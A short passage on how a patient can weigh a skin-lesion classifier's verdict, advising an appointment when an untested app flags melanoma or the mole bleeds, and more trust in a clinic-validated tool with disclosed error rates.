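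A patient should book an appointment if an untested phone app flags her mole as looking like melanoma, or if the mole has been bleeding, even if the app rates it harmless. She can reasonably give much more weight to an all-clear from her clinic's classifier if the clinic has tested the current version on patients like her, told her how often its all-clears are wrong, and knows about the bleeding.
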